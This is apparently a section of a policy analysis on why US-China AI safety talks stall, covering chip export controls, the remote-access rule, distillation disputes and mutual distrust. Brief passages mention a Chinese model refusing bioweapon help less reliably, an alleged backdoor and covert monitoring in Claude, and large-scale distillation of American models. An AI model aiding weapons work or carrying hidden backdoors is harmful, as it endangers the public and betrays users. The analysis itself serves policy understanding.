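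Chips are already part of any discussion of AI, whereas Beijing has to change the subject to bring up an arms sale. Suppose an American official proposes that both countries limit the computing power used to train a model. His Chinese counterpart can reply that Washington already limits China's computing power by deciding which chips Chinese companies may buy, and that it should remove this limit before asking for another. The American cannot agree, because one purpose of the controls is to slow Chinese AI. The two could meet for years and have the same conversation each time, so technology controls explain more easily why talks are shallow than why they are rare.

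If technology controls are the deeper barrier, Chinese officials can be expected to bring them up in AI talks as well as in trade talks. A new control should delay the next AI session or end the talks. When Washington relaxes a control, the two sides should meet more often or agree on more.

### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, has said that its 2022 and 2023 controls restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The October 2022 rules defined an advanced chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its best chips with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS therefore replaced connection speed with "performance density", roughly the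 computing power per square millimetre of chip. It also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that met the new standard. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside AI processors. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed organisations without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). By then the controls went well beyond weapons. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the December rules as "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI" and at holding back its chip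 industry.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating US law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The change therefore helped other countries much more than it helped China.

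Trump's policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times. His administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 in spring 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December, AMD's chief executive said her company had licences to sell one of its chips to China and would pay the 15%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was lobbying to sell the more powerful H200 but was unsure China would accept it, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Trump approved H200 sales a few days later.

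Huang's doubts were justified. The American terms of January 2026 require sellers to give the US government a share of the revenue and to send the chips through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering and hidden access. In late May, Fudan University's AI governance centre cited a Reuters report, published during that month's summit, that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each but Nvidia had yet to deliver any. The licensed chips were still not moving in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Beijing has let a few companies buy the H200 in limited quantities, and Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders", as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. Both governments now restrict this trade, so permission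 to buy an H200 is a weaker inducement for Beijing than it might have been in 2023.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid many of these controls by renting chips abroad. Engineers in Beijing can train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre, without the chips ever entering China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had gained around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued against selling advanced chips to China, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would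 get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips.

BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop companies from getting around its existing restrictions by using chips remotely in other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is enough for useful work, but developers train the leading models on many times that number.

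BIS has tried to close the obvious ways around the limit. It adds up the computing power at linked sites, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work among several data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, and that BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers. Chips already in place can require new permission if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report to BIS.

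The controls stop short of a complete ban. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes, and data centres with Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. If the rule took effect on 19 November as planned, that period ends in mid-February 2027, more than a month after the trade truce is due to expire. Washington can still decide how strictly to apply the rule, so Beijing has a reason to wait before retaliating.

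BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent had pushed it through. Bessent also leads the American side in the AI talks. In his New York speech, six days before the rule came out, he warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese negotiators who discuss AI safety with him are therefore talking to the official behind the newest control, and they will probably raise it at some point.

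### Distillation and access to American models

In 2026 the dispute spread from chips to AI models. Developers can improve a weaker model through distillation, which means asking a stronger model a large number of questions and training the weaker one on the answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to distill theirs. Before the May summit, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, and called for intelligence agencies and companies to share more information about the campaigns. According to Fudan University, the American AI company Anthropic published a report on the second day of the summit warning that distillation, rented chips and loopholes in the controls could help Chinese laboratories narrow the gap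 to a few months.

A month before the summit, Anthropic had refused to give Beijing access to a new model that it considered too risky to release, according to a New York Times report relayed by Semafor. Anthropic is a private company, and no export rule appears to have forced its decision. But the refusal shows how a technology dispute could prevent an agreement at level 3. If Chinese specialists ran a shared test on a dangerous American model, they would have to send it many questions and record its answers, which is also how distillation works. An American official who believes the White House memorandum would want to keep them away from the model. Each government could instead test its own country's models and exchange results with the other, but then each would have to trust the other's figures.

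Specialists can discuss testing without handing over a model. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes that the two sides compare how they organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would exclude the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data, and specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. This looks workable and would leave the controls unchanged. It would be a modest form of level 3, because neither government would learn much about what the other's best systems can do.

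### What each side wanted in Geneva

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 supports the technology explanation better than anything since. Singer writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts "motivated to lift export controls". *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports, citing former Biden administration officials, that the Chinese tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the controls. Washington refused to lift the controls in exchange for progress on safety.

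Singer's contrast between the delegations is slightly oversimplified. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but it also included staff from the science and industry ministries, who presumably knew something about the technology. The Americans were not all technical experts either, and one of their two leaders, Tarun Chhabra, had worked on the chip controls at the White House. He and the Commerce Department officials in the delegation could have told their superiors what China might offer in return for easing the controls.

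China's public account confirms that the controls came up. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, Chinese state radio said that Beijing had objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. It also said that China was willing to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework for AI, but did not make this conditional on easing the controls. Both sides therefore agree that China complained, but only the American side has said that China set a condition. The former officials had a reason to blame Beijing for the failure of a meeting that their own administration arranged. Their account is still plausible, because Beijing thought the complaint important enough to include in a very short public summary.

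The controls probably did more to make the Geneva meeting fruitless than to prevent another one. A week before Geneva, the Commerce Department revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, and the Chinese delegation still came. Three months after the meeting, Beijing still listed a second round among its plans. Fudan University's centre criticises the controls at length but does not blame them for the lapse in talks. It writes that the second round "was never placed on the agenda" after Trump took office.

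### New controls and the timing of talks

| Change in the controls | Direction | What happened next in AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: stricter test for chips, more countries | Tighter | Biden and Xi agreed a month later to start AI talks |
| December 2024 and January 2025: memory, 140 organisations, AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | No second round; Trump took office |
| Spring 2025: H20 ban | Tighter | No talks to interrupt |
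| Summer 2025: H20 sales allowed again | Looser | No agreement on AI talks for most of a year |
| December 2025: H200 sales allowed | Looser | Agreement in May 2026 to launch AI talks |
| November 2026: overseas data centres | Tighter | The presidents met three days later; no separate AI session announced |

The timing gives little support to the claim that controls prevent meetings. The two governments first agreed to talk about AI a month after Washington considerably tightened the controls. Only the rules of December 2024 and January 2025 were followed by a long gap in talks, and the change of president explains that gap at least as well. Easing the controls has not reliably led to talks either. After Washington lifted the H20 ban, the two governments held no AI talks for over a year. The H200 decision came five months before the May agreement, but the chips had not arrived by then.

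Beijing retaliates against chip controls differently from how it retaliates over Taiwan. In December 2024 it responded to new American controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A gallium shortage puts pressure on the American companies and officials who influence export policy. Beijing has little reason to cancel an AI safety meeting instead, because that would not put pressure on them.

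### The silence of 2026

Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that the lack of attention to export controls at the September summit was "especially strange", because Xi had regularly raised them with Biden. US Trade Representative Greer, who attended the AI talks in New York on 20 September, said nobody had brought up export controls there. Neither government mentioned them in its published results of the summit five days later. If technology controls were the deeper barrier, they would be expected to come up, as they did in Geneva.

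Greer also told CNBC that the American side had taken national security controls "off the table" in that week's trade talks. He may have meant that Washington had refused in advance to discuss them. If so, Beijing could still have cared about the controls despite the silence about them, but it was willing to talk about AI risk without any prospect of relief. According to the former Biden officials, it was not willing to do that in 2024.

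Greer's account warrants caution because he is the only participant known to have described the New York talks in this detail, and American officials have contradicted each other on this subject before. In May, Greer said that chip controls were "not a major topic" at the Beijing summit. Trump said the next day that the issue "didn't come up" and then, according to Fudan University, that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Chinese officials also kept complaining in public. On the day Beijing published the September results, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI, probably a reference to the controls.

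### The protest before Shenzhen

The rule on overseas data centres was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry protested that the rule departed from the presidents' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Neither ministry threatened to suspend the AI dialogue in its published remarks, and the commerce ministry asked Washington to settle the matter by consultation.

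In the week of a major new control, both presidents spoke of doing more together on AI. At the summit, Xi said the two countries should keep disagreements they could not resolve immediately from escalating. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump as the meeting opened. In its readout, China nonetheless promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

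The chip rule may, however, have prevented one AI meeting, as the technology account would predict. The two governments had promised an AI exchange for November, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that officials were expected to hold it around the summit and that the rule could affect the discussion. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session. But nobody on either side has blamed the rule for this, and Beijing had no obvious reason to hide the connection after protesting so openly about the rule.

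### Why the controls mattered less in 2026

The most common explanation is that China needs American chips less than it did. If the Chinese government expects to replace the H200 with domestic chips, it will not give up much for access to it. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling to 21% from 34% in 2025. Chan told The Korea Times that "China's growing confidence" in making its own chips was the biggest change since 2022.

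TrendForce's figures are a better measure of China's independence from foreign chips than of the strength of its own. The foreign share would fall even if Chinese chips were poor, because Washington restricts exports and Beijing limits purchases. The estimates also vary with what people count. Fudan University gives Chinese chips just over 41% of domestic AI accelerator shipments in 2025, while TrendForce's figures imply about two-thirds of the server market for Chinese suppliers that year. Domestic market figures also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the Institute for Progress expected to matter a great deal. When Washington announced the November rule, shares in the Chinese AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Investors evidently thought that Chinese AI companies still needed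 foreign computing power and would now have to buy more at home.

The trade truce is a better explanation. Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 to pause their escalating tariffs and export controls. The Business Times describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept minerals flowing to the United States. Under such a bargain, Beijing doesn't need to demand relief in every AI meeting, because its control over minerals is a better way to discourage new restrictions. Making trouble could also put the truce at risk. This explains both Beijing's silence in September, when the bargain held, and its anger in November, when Washington broke it. If Chinese chips had made the controls irrelevant, the November protest would be hard to understand.

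Beijing has so far kept its side of the truce. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the new rule, and Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. He may also hope Trump will soften the policy. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump has said he wants China to get only "older chips", but also that China will make its own if America refuses to sell. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing sees these divisions and regards Trump as its "best option".

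Paul Triolo suggests that silence may suit both governments. Powerful groups in Washington want tighter controls, and powerful groups in Beijing want self-reliance, so neither government wants its public to see anything that looks like a concession. "Neither side will acknowledge progress on any of these issues," he told The Korea Times. This could explain the missing lines in the September documents, but it explains less well why Greer said the subject did not come up in the talks, unless he was also being discreet.

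Triolo also warned in September that Chinese officials would view any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement and "retaliate strongly" by restricting rare earths and the equipment for processing them. Washington announced a new control in November, and Beijing did not retaliate, at least that month. The MATCH Act, which the Senate has included in its annual defence bill, may be a harder test. It would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. Chinese chipmakers still depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the act would threaten the self-reliance that Chan credits for Beijing's patience.

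If Beijing retaliated over such a law, it would probably start with minerals again and leave the AI talks alone. But the AI talks now share a channel with the trade talks. That may protect them from a quarrel over Taiwan, since Beijing kept its trade channels open in 2022. It protects them much less from a quarrel over chips, because He Lifeng and Bessent would have to deal with the retaliation themselves and might have no time or goodwill left for AI safety. Chip controls could then become a barrier to meeting, which they have not been so far.

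### Chips made in Taiwan

The disputes over chips and Taiwan both involve Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Because TSMC uses American equipment and software, Washington claims the right to decide which chips it may make for Chinese customers. The controls would be much weaker without TSMC's compliance. In late 2024, analysts found TSMC-made parts in Huawei's AI processors, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories to check more carefully whom they are producing for. The November 2026 rule tightens these checks further.

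Taiwanese law does not yet treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, so prosecutors have to charge smugglers with other offences. Taipei now plans to add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make shipping them to China without permission a criminal offence. Economic affairs minister Kung Ming-hsin said in October that some Taiwanese controls would "correspond to American ones" because of commitments in the island's 2026 trade deal with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* (2026). He did not say when the change would take effect.

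Such a law would combine Beijing's grievances over Taiwan and technology controls. Under an agreement with Washington, a government Beijing regards as illegitimate would be sending people to prison for selling goods to the mainland. If Beijing suspended AI talks after the first trial under the law, observers could reasonably blame either dispute.

The link also makes it harder for Washington to give way on Taiwan. Sherry Hsiao argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that competition over AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, and Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign factories, including TSMC's. Nvidia's newest computing platform, by contrast, relies on 150 suppliers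 in Taiwan. If Hsiao is right, Beijing would want Taiwan even if its factories closed, while an American president who weakened support for the island would put the US AI industry at risk.

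## Distrust and the suspicion that AI safety is a tool of containment

Washington justifies its chip controls on grounds of national security. Many people in China consider that a pretext for holding the country back, and they are equally suspicious of American talk of AI safety. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, takes part in unofficial talks with American specialists. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao writes that China widely perceives "a strategic intent to contain China's development" behind American language about security.

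The suspicion of containment is narrower than general distrust, in which each side discounts the other's promises. Suppose Washington proposes that both countries test new models for their ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and then exchange the results. A Chinese official who distrusts Washington will wonder whether the American results are honest. An official who suspects containment may believe the American results but worry that Washington will use the Chinese ones to persuade other countries to ban Chinese models. Inspectors could resolve the doubt about honesty but not the worry about a ban, because a rule can hold China back even when everyone obeys it.

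### Official positions and state media

Chinese officials rarely say outright that AI safety is a tool of containment. They usually assert a right to develop AI and take part in governing it. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a United Nations meeting that AI governance should protect all countries' right to develop AI and give them an equal part in decisions (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). That year, China's delegation also told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the global ban on those weapons, that a few countries must not monopolise the development and governance of AI (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*).

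Xi came closer to the accusation in July 2026. He said that the world must keep AI under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). He did not name the United States, but most listeners must have understood that he meant it.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi's September remark about a "defensive posture" is also a government position. In the official English version, published in Global Times' *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship*, the two countries would use their strengths "rather than guard against each other". Wang attributed this idea to both presidents. But China Review News Agency, a Hong Kong outlet, attributes it to the Chinese side alone, and the White House's three sentences on AI contain nothing like it. The remark is weak evidence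 that China suspects AI safety is a tool of containment, because Wang objected to American wariness in general and did not mention safety rules.

At the same briefing, Wang said the presidents had agreed to build relations on three principles. He said one of them, "fairness", includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Two days later, the foreign ministry said the AI dialogue rests on the same principles, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. American AI policy is already unfair by that definition, since Trump boasts of his country's lead and intends to keep it.

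State media and scholars make the accusation directly. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, Thorbecke reports. The account's own article of 1 October, CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), is milder. In it, the account asks who will make the rules and argues that other countries are unlikely to accept global AI standards that the United States writes without China.

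In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged American companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI. A Global Times editorial called this a "Cold War playbook" and said the true aim was to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A China Daily editorial dismissed the calls by Amodei and two other American AI leaders as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan University's Institute of International Studies, was suspicious of the talks themselves. He told reporters at a defence forum in Beijing that Washington was offering dialogue as another way to delay China's AI, so China "must be very careful", according to UDN's *AI成川習會重點 陸學者稱「要非常小心」*. He still wanted the two governments to discuss the risks.

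The Communist Party controls the newspapers, and Yuyuan Tantian has enough access to quote people involved in China's negotiations, so these editorials are not independent opinion. But they do not commit the government, and Beijing can still join talks that they warn against. When reporters asked the foreign ministry about Amodei's proposal, its spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but did not call safety a pretext.

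### Grounds for the suspicion

Amodei, one of the most prominent American advocates of an AI slowdown, has given Chinese commentators material for the argument that AI safety is a tool of containment. He wants democracies to stay ahead of China, backs limits on chip exports, and has called for measures that would slow China's AI enough to widen the American lead, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. But he does not make American policy, and Trump rejected his proposal.

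The US government has taken smaller steps that fit the suspicion better. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) lists American cybersecurity restrictions on imports of Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters, and proposals for extra security reviews of Chinese AI models. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as a Chinese researcher told Yuyuan Tantian. An American official might say that these measures do not concern AI safety, which is about accidents and loss of control, but a Chinese negotiator who hears a proposal for AI *anquan* has already seen Washington use *anquan* to keep Chinese products out.

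Even a safety rule written in good faith could burden China more than the United States. Chinese developers favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), by Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University and Carl Schonander, a former US diplomat, cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Thorbecke cites research by Concordia AI, a group based in Beijing and Singapore, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release over the previous year. If both countries required every model to pass the same test before release, Chinese companies would probably have more work to do.

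Beijing could accept that burden if it believed that the purpose was safety. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A rule restricting open-weight models would appear to rest on that premise, since about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones.

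Beijing makes security accusations against American AI too. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. In August an account tied to CCTV accused Claude of "covert monitoring", according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*. American companies worried about losing the Chinese market could suspect that these warnings are protectionist, just as Chinese companies suspect American warnings are.

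### What Americans suspect

American critics of the talks mainly charge that Beijing uses them to win concessions, learn about American systems, and gain time. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, made the first charge after the plan for talks became public in May. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he thinks Beijing sees Washington's eagerness to talk as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap in AI. The best evidence for this is that China tied safety to relief from the controls in Geneva, according to former Biden officials. But if Greer's account is right, nobody raised export controls at the New York session in September 2026, which is the best evidence against the charge.

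The fear that China would learn about American systems draws on the dispute over distillation. Bessent has called Chinese developers' use of American models theft, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026). But distilling a model requires access to it, which a meeting of officials does not provide. The concern applies better to a joint test at level 3 than to talks at level 1.

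Former US officials argue that a dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities in AI, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Other Americans say Beijing wants talks for the same purpose. Seeking such insight is a sensible reason to meet a rival, but it also gives Chinese security officials a reason not to send their best engineers to the talks.

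The charge about time is that Washington would slow its companies under an agreement while China carried on. David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to Trump, said that China had "already rejected" a slower pace, and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If China has openly refused to slow down, it has not deceived anyone on this point. Sacks's argument about verification is stronger, but it applies to an agreement at level 4, which neither government has proposed. The talks so far have not delayed American companies, because nobody has agreed to slow anything. That also counts against Wu's fear, which is the reverse of Sacks's.

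American distrust has a basis in past agreements. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets. Three years later American officials accused China of breaking the promise. China's conduct over COVID-19 bears more directly on the incident channel. Schaefer thinks it suggests that after a major AI incident China would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

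The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, reads Beijing more favourably. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements since 2017 that support international cooperation on AI. These statements make it hard to argue that Beijing invented its interest for the 2026 talks. But they are easy to make, and a government that wanted concessions would make them too.

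These doubts reach the top of the US government. In mid-September, Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China on AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). The team held the New York talks on 20 September anyway.

### Trust as a condition and trust as a result

Xiao offers a cultural explanation for why distrust is so hard to overcome. In Western security practice, she writes, governments build trust gradually through rules and transparency, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as "a precondition for cooperation rather than its natural byproduct". If she is right, an American official might propose a modest exchange of test results to start building trust, but his Chinese counterpart would think it made no sense until trust existed, so they could fail to agree even if both acted in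 good faith.

Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said in September that China and the United States would struggle to cooperate on technical matters unless they first reached some consensus at a "philosophical level" about what AI is for, UDN reports.

China has nevertheless signed several agreements with the United States without trusting it. Xi made the 2015 promise on hacking while Washington was preparing to sanction Chinese companies for hacking. In November 2024 he agreed to the pledge on nuclear weapons, four months after Beijing refused further arms control talks. China agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, after a summer in which, by Xiao's own account, mistrust grew.

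These agreements may not contradict her theory, which concerns "technologically sensitive domains", because a pledge or a telephone line gives away no technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder for her theory to explain. China ratified it in 1997, and it lets international inspectors visit chemical plants in member countries, including China and the United States. Beijing did not need to trust Washington for this, because the rules bound both countries equally and neither controlled the inspectors. This may partly explain why Chinese officials keep asking for the United Nations to play the central role in AI.

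The American half of the contrast, that trust results from cooperation, is no more reliable. Sacks also treats trust as a condition when he argues against an agreement because "we don't have trust". Xiao herself does not follow the theory strictly. In her March essay she calls strategic trust in AI "unrealistic" and recommends cooperating without it, on matters such as exchanging information about AI failures. In September she wrote that emergency contact points could serve as an initial confidence-building measure, which treats trust as a result of cooperation.

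The record fits a simpler explanation, that both governments will sign a text without trusting each other when a breach would do them little harm, but ask for trust once they would have to reveal something valuable. If so, distrust explains little about level 2 declarations and much more about level 3.

### Officials without experts

If distrust holds back the talks, officials would likely treat detailed technical proposals as traps. Each government would then leave the talks to diplomats and other generalists, who have few secrets to give away, and the two countries' experts would have less contact.

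In 2026, American officials proposed a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, and at least one round of dedicated AI talks before Xi's visit, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). After many delays, they had to fit AI into trade talks. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had so little time in New York that they mainly stated their attitudes and concerns, and that they planned to take up specifics in November.

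Beijing may have avoided the working group because it suspected a trap, but there is no direct evidence for this. Division within Trump's team could also have caused the delay. Xiao says Beijing has consistently called for substantive technical engagement, and she recommends a regular joint technical working group. She also faults Beijing for never publishing an agenda for the dialogue, which left Americans to propose most of the items. Without proposals of its own, Beijing will find it easier to suspect the American ones.

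Generalists might lead these talks even if the two countries were friends. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap": the people who understand frontier models work in companies and universities and cannot commit a government. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, and that the talks exclude export controls and access to American models. This could remove some reasons for suspicion, but a Chinese official might see the exclusion of export controls as proof that Washington wants to discuss only its own concerns.

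In May 2026, Xiao wrote in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that unofficial dialogues had "continued quietly" and covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. In September, however, she wrote that Chinese and American researchers had increasingly limited opportunities to engage directly. She wants meetings in third countries or online, where researchers need not fear that taking part will make later travel or exchanges harder.

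Both can be true, since organisers can keep holding a few closed meetings with invited participants while visits, conferences and joint research dwindle. Xiao's account is good testimony, but it is weak evidence of the size of the decline, because she gives no figures and, as someone who runs such meetings, has an interest in more of them. Yuyuan Tantian's October article offers her some support. It describes the Western AI safety community as an elite circle with very few Chinese members, even though its discussions constantly turn to China.

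### What unofficial talks have produced

The closed meetings have produced more written work than the governments have. Xiao's centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They published an interim report, and each side also issued three reports on AI terms. Defining terms is useful, even if it may seem a small achievement for seven years, because an incident channel will not work well if an American official reports that a model has "escaped" and his Chinese counterpart does not know what that covers.

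MacCarthy and Schonander credit these meetings with helping to prepare the official session in Geneva. They also point to a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists. The incident channel also came partly from unofficial work. The two founders of AI Safety Connect, a group with close ties to the United Nations, told Yuyuan Tantian that they had long worked to establish a US–China channel. They are now discussing with Chinese and American colleagues how AI laboratories in both countries could report incidents to each other while coordinating with their governments.

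Participants tend to credit their own meetings, but the two presidents might have agreed on a hotline without them. The texts do show that Chinese and American specialists can agree on wording while their governments distrust each other. They could do this partly because definitions reveal nothing about what either country's best systems can do. A joint report with test results from unreleased Chinese and American models would be much better evidence that experts can work around distrust, but nobody appears to have produced one.

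### WAICO and Pax Silica

The two governments are also building separate international groups for AI. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). The US-led group, Pax Silica, brings together allies and partners to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other materials that AI requires.

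Xiao reports that some people in Washington interpret WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. But China proposed WAICO five months before Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025. The two groups also have different purposes, so a country could in principle sell minerals through Pax Silica and discuss AI rules in WAICO.

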